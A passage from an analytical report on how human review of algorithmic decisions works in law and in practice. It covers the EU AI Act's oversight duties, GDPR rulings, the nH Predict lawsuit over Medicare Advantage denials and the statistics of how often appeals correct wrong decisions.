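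The percentages probably predict real verdicts poorly, because the participants read a short story and answered a question, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. The experiment also can't show whether participants valued the second look or the radiologist having formed her own opinion first, because the two occurred together.

Even so, a radiologist who hears about these results has a reason to accept flags that she thinks are wrong. She is unlikely to be sued for ordering another scan for a healthy patient, but if she wrongly dismisses a flag, the patient's lawyer can show the jury that a machine had found the bleed. In the formula for weighted errors, she will act as though ℓ, the relative weight of a false positive, were lower than it is for the patient. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that patients then face anxiety and further tests,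 and everyone else pays more for care.

Hospitals can reduce this pressure in two ways, according to the experiments. One is to tell jurors how often the AI is wrong. In the first study, when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient, but only a third did if they knew how often the AI's negative results were wrong. In AJMC's interview *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), the psychologist Michael Bernstein suggests that people otherwise overestimate the AI's accuracy. He adds that knowing the error rate made participants more sympathetic to radiologists who had wrongly disagreed with the AI. A hospital can give jurors these error rates only if it has measured them.

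The other option is to have radiologists read each scan both before and after seeing the AI's answer, which, as Bernstein points out, takes more time. There is little evidence that forming a judgment before seeing the AI's answer makes decisions more accurate, so double reading could protect a hospital's radiologists in court without helping its patients much.

Radiologists already expect to bear much of the legal risk from AI. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41 per cent expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm from an AI system, while another 41 per cent favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

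### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for human review between the provider, which develops a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively and prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Those overseeing it must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias and interpret outputs correctly. They must also be able to disregard or override an output and stop the system safely. These requirements apply only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate, so a tool that scores loan applications may not need all the same measures as a factory robot.

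The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

Much of this matches the four conditions. The rules on overriding and stopping concern a reviewer's power, and those on understanding and interpreting concern her knowledge. Sterz and colleagues find little in the law about her intentions, since it mostly regulates conduct, although the threat of penalties gives organisations a reason to take oversight seriously. They also criticise Article 14 for listing automation bias but no other psychological problem, and for requiring people to understand a system's output but not its input.

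Neither list sets a minimum time per case or a minimum correction rate. "Necessary support" could reasonably include time, but a court may have to decide whether it does. Until then, organisations may do very little. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies asked about human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. A chart can show who has authority, but not whether that person has ever used it or how many cases they get each day.

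Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as policing, employment and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have to meet EU safety law, it postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. If VioGén counts as high-risk, Spanish police will have to comply with Article 26 from December 2027 at the earliest.

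The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, cites delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations as reasons for easing the burden on companies. It also weakens a separate training duty, so that organisations that previously had to ensure their staff had sufficient AI literacy must now take measures to support its development. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the specific duty to give reviewers competence, training, authority and support is unchanged.

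The delay gives deployers time to measure their reviewers' workload, but the standards are still missing. Sterz and colleagues warned in 2024 that standards bodies had little guidance on what "effective" oversight means, and that courts might later reject the standards those bodies wrote. A deployer could follow a standard closely and still have a judge rule its review ineffective.

### When a person counts as involved

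Article 22 of the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Green found that 20 of the 41 policies he surveyed restrict solely automated decisions. An obvious way around such a rule is to add a person who approves everything, so courts and legislators have had to decide how much that person must do before the decision is no longer solely automated.

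The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court was concerned that the applicant could otherwise be left without an explanation, because only the agency can explain the score and it doesn't make the lending decision.

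The "draws strongly" test makes it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding an employee after the score is produced. The test has no numerical threshold, and a high acceptance rate would not be enough to decide whether it is met. A court would need to know what the lender's staff looked at and what happened when they disagreed with a score.

Uber deactivated the accounts of drivers whom its systems had flagged for suspected fraud, and argued that employees in its risk team had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this argument, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023 because Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge those employees had. A company that wants to rely on human review therefore needs evidence of what its reviewers did.

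The United Kingdom has since put the idea into legislation. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. This is a stricter test of what counts as human review, but the Act also lets organisations make more decisions without a person than before, provided they offer certain safeguards. It keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records.

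Some American states regulate the reviewer's work more directly. Arizona's HB 2175, passed in 2025, requires an insurer's medical director to review a claim individually before the insurer denies it as not medically necessary. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from another source. Signing denials in batches would be hard to reconcile with that rule. But the law sets no minimum review time, so an insurer could argue that it had complied even if the director opened each file for only ten seconds.

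California's privacy regulations define human involvement in terms close to those of Sterz and colleagues. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses must follow the regulations' provisions on automated decisions from January 2027, including for important employment decisions such as firing. A manager who receives only a productivity score and a button to confirm a dismissal would not count as involved, because she has no other information to analyse.

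### Whether the law should rely on reviewers

Green doubts that better definitions will solve the problem. He reads the research as showing that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. He argues that a law requiring review then causes harm of its own, because it makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. An agency that might have had to defend its algorithm can instead say that a person makes the final decision. Elish describes how an operator can end up with the blame after an accident, and Green argues that legislation can set this up in advance.

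He proposes that legislators move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing why one is appropriate. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, is untrustworthy or does not suit the decision, the agency should not use it, even with a reviewer. If the agency plans to rely on human review, it would have to give evidence that people can do it and that the algorithm improves their decisions. The agency would have to publish its justification and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved that justification.

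The demand for evidence is the strongest part of the proposal. A pharmaceutical company can't sell a drug on the grounds that a doctor will notice if it doesn't work, and a welfare agency should not be able to defend a bad algorithm on the grounds that a reviewer will notice its mistakes. Public approval is less certain to help, because a majority may approve a system whose mistakes fall on a minority, and the public may find a flawed algorithm as hard to recognise as a reviewer does.

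Green's summary of the evidence also looks too pessimistic now. He published it in 2022, before the more encouraging trials of risk scores in Colorado and AI breast screening in Sweden. Neither trial shows that review works wherever a law requires it, and the bail judges whose overrides made decisions worse are evidence for Green's view. But the results vary too much between settings to support a general claim that people can't review AI outputs effectively.

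Institutional approval also can't replace a reviewer who has information about a case that the algorithm lacks. Green objects to assuming that review works, but his proposal still allows such a reviewer where an agency has shown that it does.

Sterz and colleagues reply to critics such as Green that we shouldn't give up on human oversight before working out what makes it effective. They point to studies in which people did catch a system's errors, including the study of the Allegheny hotline. If review fails because reviewers lack time or authority, the remedy may be to give them both. Green could answer that agencies seldom do so. Many adopt algorithms to save money, and a reviewer who reads every file uses up some of the savings.

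The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what the human is for. A person may be there to correct errors, take over when a system breaks down, give reasons for a decision, treat the people affected with dignity, take responsibility, or slow things down. They want lawmakers to choose a purpose and then regulate the person and the machine as one system designed to achieve it.

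A reviewer's needs depend on the purpose of the review. When an agency decides to stop someone's disability benefit, a reviewer who is there to correct errors needs the medical records and enough time to read them, and she may never have to meet the claimant. If she is there so that the claimant can speak to a human being, she needs an hour and a quiet room, and a low correction rate would not mean she had failed. If she is there to slow the agency down, a compulsory delay might work as well and cost less. *Don't blame me* similarly distinguishes preventing unethical outcomes, which requires knowledge and a meaningful choice, from improving performance, where limits on both may matter less.

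This answers part of Green's criticism, because evidence that reviewers rarely improve accuracy does not count against a reviewer whose job is to listen. But it also lets an agency claim, after a bad evaluation, that its reviewers were only ever there to protect dignity. The argument works only if the agency states the reviewers' purpose before the system is in use and accepts a test that fits it. To that extent, matching the role to its purpose requires something like Green's written justification.

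The justification would also have to describe the job reviewers will actually do. Suppose a welfare agency expects 100,000 outputs a year and has tested reviewers who spent ten minutes on each. If each full-time reviewer has 1,500 hours a year for reviewing, the agency needs about 11 of them. If its budget pays for two, they will have less than two minutes per case, and the public can learn little from the test about how many errors they will correct. The agency would have to repeat the test at two minutes, hire nine more people, or admit that most of its decisions will have no effective review.

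## How affected people contest a decision

If a reviewer has too little time to catch an error, the person it harms may be the only one who notices. She then has to find out what went wrong and persuade somebody to change the decision, often while she is ill, out of work or short of money.

American health insurance is an unusually well-documented example. Medicare Advantage is the private alternative to Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The government pays each insurer a fixed sum per member, so the insurer keeps more if it pays for less care. Nearly all members need their insurer's approval in advance, called prior authorization, for some expensive services, such as a stay in a skilled nursing facility, where patients recover after leaving hospital.

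### From the seventeenth day to the appeal

A patient entered such a facility on 3 June 2019. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a document about the case from naviHealth, a company that manages this kind of care for insurers. NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, appears to have projected from the experience of "similar patients" that the patient would need 16.6 days there. The patient's attorney says naviHealth denied further coverage on the 17th day.

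A patient in this position first has to learn that an algorithm was involved. Without the projection, she cannot tell a denial on day 17 from any other. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approve or deny using technology such as AI, according to *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), a study by the American health policy organisation KFF. But a patient could not learn from an annual total what happened in her own case.

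She also needs to know the insurer's reasons. Since 1 January 2026, insurers have had to give specific reasons when they deny prior authorization, according to California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six Year High*. If the insurer writes in its letter that she can now climb stairs safely, she or her therapist can dispute that, but if it writes only that the stay is no longer medically necessary, they have to guess what it got wrong.

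A decision may rest on a false fact about a patient, such as a record that she walks without help. It may also rest on a poor comparison, such as when she has dementia and most of the "similar patients" did not. She can spot the false fact herself, but she can't check the comparison because she can't see the other patients' information. Her doctor can answer either error with evidence about her, such as therapy notes showing that she still needs two people to help her out of bed.

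The first appeal usually goes back to the insurer. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. KFF notes that this review is not automatic in Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) or in the Affordable Care Act insurance marketplaces. A Medicare patient whose insurer stops covering a stay already under way can use a separate fast-track appeal to an outside body.

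Even if she wins, the insurer may correct only her file. Other patients with dementia will get the same bad projection unless somebody looks for them. The people who can help her each see a different part of the problem:

| Who helps | Where they help most | What they can see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Finding the error, adding evidence | The patient and her medical records | The algorithm and the insurer's other decisions |
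| Lawyer | Getting reasons, going to court | The contract and, during a lawsuit, internal documents | Anything the court lets the company withhold |
| Union | Spotting a pattern | Decisions about many members, such as dismissals after low productivity scores | How the employer's system produced the scores |
| Welfare adviser | Starting the appeal, meeting the deadline | The rules, and letters to many clients | The score behind a letter |
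| Ombudsman | Getting an independent view, finding similar cases | The organisation's own file on the complaint | Errors that nobody has complained about |

A doctor can win an appeal without knowing that an algorithm exists, because she only has to show that her patient needs care. To get the algorithm changed, someone must compare many cases or read the company's documents. An ombudsman may be well placed to do both, but many ombudsmen can only recommend a remedy.

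### The share of denials that appeals correct

The latest figures that allow a full calculation are for 2024. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7 per cent. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of these denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 per cent of those. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of all denials that appeals corrected:

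0.115 × 0.807 = 0.093

Appeals therefore changed about 9.3 per cent of denials, or some 380,000. The other 3.7 million stood.

In 2025, the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 per cent of standard (non-urgent) requests and overturned 67 per cent of the denials that patients appealed, according to KFF's newest figures. Insurers have to publish these percentages but not the number of appeals, so nobody can calculate from these percentages what share of all denials were overturned on appeal. If patients again appealed 11.5 per cent of denials, that share would be about 7.7 per cent. The fall from 80.7 to 67 per cent does not show that appeals became harder to win, because the newer figures leave out urgent requests and smaller insurers, and KFF weighted them by each insurer's membership.

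The 2024 reversal rate of four in five may not hold for all denials, because patients do not appeal at random. A doctor is more likely to spend an hour on an appeal if she thinks the denial is absurd, so the appealed denials may be wrong much more often than the rest. They may also be wrong less often, if the patients with the strongest cases are too ill to appeal. Even if every reversal corrected a real error and every upheld denial was right, the 2024 data would be compatible with an overall error rate anywhere from 9.3 per cent (if none of the unappealed denials were wrong) to 97.8 per cent (if all of them were).

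A reversal also doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong on the evidence available. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. The patient waits for care in either case, but better forms would help when documents are missing, while fixing misjudgments would take better reviewers.

A random sample of all denials gives a much better estimate. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department published a study of one such sample, 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Experts found that 13 per cent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2019, patients appealed 7.5 per cent of denials and insurers overturned more than 80 per cent of those, or about 6 per cent of all denials. If the sample was typical of the year, appeals corrected at most about half of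 the wrong denials.

The problem is more visible in skilled nursing. HHS OIG's later report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, covers 19 insurers in June 2024. They denied 12 per cent of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. Patients appealed 18 per cent of the denials, and insurers overturned 95 per cent of those, so appeals reversed about 17 per cent of all denials. NaviHealth handled half of all the requests, and insurers overturned 97 per cent of its denials that were appealed. The inspector general concluded that some patients had initially been refused care they needed, and was concerned about those who never appealed.

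UnitedHealth, which owns naviHealth, overturned 99.7 per cent of its appealed denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. A reversal rate that high is as hard to interpret as a very high acceptance rate. The second reviewers may have examined each file and found nearly every denial wrong, or they may have given way to anyone who complained because a nursing facility stay costs less than a dispute. The inspector general has suggested that automatic independent review encourages Medicare Advantage insurers to check their denials carefully at the first appeal, which may be why they reverse more of them than insurers in the other two markets.

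Patients lose time even when their appeal succeeds. *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care*, from the Medicare Rights Center, an American advice charity, reports that those who appealed waited around six days for a decision, and 17 per cent waited ten or more. Many wait in a hospital bed they no longer need.

### What the nH Predict lawsuit has settled

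Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's insurance arm, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In November 2023, his estate and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in Minnesota, alleging that the companies used nH Predict instead of doctors to deny care.

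The lawsuit is also the source of a widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. That figure is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. If both figures are right, the appeals provide almost no information about the error rate among the 99.8 per cent who did not appeal.

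UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum says that nH Predict is not used to make coverage decisions, only to help inform families and carers about what the patient may need. But a forecast could still influence those decisions. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that, according to internal documents, naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the algorithm's projection (about four hours for a projected stay of 16.6 days), and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

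The court has not yet decided the case. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the plaintiffs pursue two claims based on their contracts. The insurer had promised in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the question is whether it did what it said. A jury could find that the insurer broke that promise without finding that any particular patient needed more care.

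The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, March 2026) gives the plaintiffs far more information than a patient could get through an appeal. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its developers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company's AI review board oversaw it. It must also produce performance evaluations of the staff who made recommendations about care. It may withhold the source code, rules, data and medical guidelines behind the tool. The plaintiffs may therefore learn what pressure reviewers were under, but they will find it hard to test the algorithm themselves.

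UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities rose from 1.4 per cent in 2019 to 12.6 per cent in 2022, its first full year with naviHealth in charge, according to the Senate subcommittee. The rise supports the suspicion that naviHealth increased denials, but it doesn't isolate the effect of its algorithm, nH Predict. Becker's reported that naviHealth denied 73 per cent of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68 per cent for inpatient rehabilitation facilities. UnitedHealth has given the court evidence that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for either type of facility. If so, naviHealth can reach very high denial rates without the algorithm.

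The case will take at least another year. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the magistrate judge gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action and required the case to be ready for trial by about 6 December 2027. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave to Amend Pleading* (2026), filed in August, argues that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review they were promised. UnitedHealth wants to reply that courts cannot reopen prices filed with a regulator, and the plaintiffs object that it raised this defence too late.

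A class action is one of the few ways to extend a correction to people who never appealed. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that members of Cigna plans asked a California court in October 2026 to let them represent 3 million people in their case over automated denials. They argue that a class action is the only realistic way to handle the case. But it can at best bring patients money years after they needed treatment. A regulator could act sooner if it saw the pattern in the denials. The inspector general recommended that the agency that runs Medicare regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor, and address problems in the first reviews. The agency neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations about skilled nursing.

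### Appeals against the removal of a post

The European Union's Digital Services Act includes several of these steps in its rules for online platforms. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user reasons and disclose whether it used automated means. Larger platforms must let users file a free complaint for at least six months after the decision. Software may make the first decision alone, but Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from making those decisions by automated means alone. Users who lose can go to a certified outside dispute body, although its decisions do not bind the platform.

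The European Commission reports that users have challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since 2024, and that platforms reversed about 30 per cent of them. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed.

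Reversal rates depend partly on which decisions people appeal, so the 30 per cent rate for moderation does not show that moderation is more accurate than Medicare Advantage denials. A user can appeal a deleted post in a minute, so many people with weak cases will try, whereas a doctor who has to collect records will probably appeal only strong cases. Making appeals easier can therefore lower the reversal rate while correcting more errors. The outside bodies review only disputes that someone has taken further, which may be one reason their reversal rate is higher.

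Platforms make billions of moderation decisions, so even 50 million reversals are a small share of them. The rule against purely automated complaint decisions sets no minimum time per case, and neither do the AI Act's duties on human oversight.

### Rights to a person and to reasons

European data protection law gives people a more general right to challenge automated decisions. Where the GDPR allows a solely automated decision because of a contract or the person's explicit consent, Article 22 gives that person the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Other articles entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

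The EU's Court of Justice explained what that phrase requires in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her creditworthiness too low. The court held that someone in her position can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, but it may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

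Suppose the agency tells a customer that she would have passed with one recent change of address instead of three. She can check whether she moved three times, and if two of the entries belong to her sister, she has found the error. If she did move three times, the explanation reveals no error for her to correct, but she can still argue that moving house is a poor reason to refuse her a phone.

The court held that if the agency objects that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two interests. The Minnesota court also had to decide how much a company must reveal, and it similarly distinguished between an account of how the system works and the code itself.

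Article 86 of the AI Act covers many decisions that fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR because a person took part in them. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. An affected person who believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights can then ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article gives her no right to a new decision, so she still needs another law or an appeals procedure to get an error corrected. Because the EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, she may have to wait until then to rely on Article 86.

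### Whom people think is fair

A right to human intervention should also make people feel that the process is fair. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita et al., 2025) examines what people look for in the human who intervenes, using interviews with 21 people about an authority that uses an algorithm to enforce a policy. Participants' judgments seemed to depend on who the decision-maker was, what type of model the authority used and where its data came from.

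The researchers then varied these three features in an experiment with 223 people. Only the decision-maker's profile changed how participants judged the decision-maker's ability, goodwill and integrity. The profile also affected their sense of fairness, through perceived ability and integrity. The type of model and the origin of the data had no detectable effect on these perceptions, although both can matter a great deal to whether a decision is right.

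In an earlier experiment, *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people about loan decisions. Explanations made participants feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight alone had an effect. People may care less about whether a human is present than about whether that human seems competent and would listen to them.

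Neither experiment measured whether anyone corrected an error. A welfare office could make its decisions seem fairer by adding a caseworker's qualifications to each letter, without changing any of the decisions. A patient who wins her appeal after ten days in a hospital bed may still feel badly treated, even though the error was corrected. An organisation has good reasons to care about both perceived fairness and error correction, but it has to measure them separately because a satisfaction survey cannot show how many wrong decisions still stand.

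### Building the challenge into the system

Marco Almada (2019), in *Human Intervention in Automated Decision-Making*, argues that the GDPR's right to intervention calls for "contestability by design", which means that designers prepare for challenges before anyone makes one. If developers think about appeals only after the system is running, a person who contests an output may find that nobody recorded the data behind it or that nobody can change the result. For nH Predict, a contestable design might store each projection with the facts it used, show both to the patient's doctor, and let the doctor correct a fact and see the new projection.

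In *Shaping Our Tools* (2020), Daniel Kluttz, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan apply contestability to the professionals who use a system. They studied lawyers who use software to find relevant documents in large lawsuits, and argue that an explanation alone leaves a professional too passive. They think she should be able to question the system, correct it and influence how it works while she uses it. This could catch some wrong decisions before they affect anyone. But if she overlooks the same thing the system does, the person affected still needs a way to object, so this kind of contestability cannot replace Almada's.

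The main objection to relying on appeals is that they favour people with time and help. Denials accounted for nearly a third of calls to the Medicare Rights Center's helpline last year, and some callers did not know how to begin an appeal. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies care to 1,000 patients who have a relative to help them and 1,000 who live alone. If 30 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second appeal, and 90 per cent of the appeals succeed, the insurer corrects 270 errors in the first group but only 45 in the second.

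Appeal rates probably depend on more than patients' persistence. In 2024, members of Kaiser's Medicare Advantage plans appealed 1.6 per cent of denials, compared with 19.9 per cent for members of CVS Health's plans. Differences in the care they requested and in the difficulty of each company's appeal procedure may explain part of this gap.

Simpler forms and free advisers would help, but patients would still have to start the process. The Medicare Rights Center therefore proposes that some claims move to the next stage automatically. Insurers could also look for wrong denials themselves. In December 2022, according to the Senate subcommittee, a UnitedHealthcare working group explored using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such a model to deny care to people who are unlikely to appeal. It could also use the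 model to find denials that would probably be overturned, and have a doctor reconsider them before the patient appeals.
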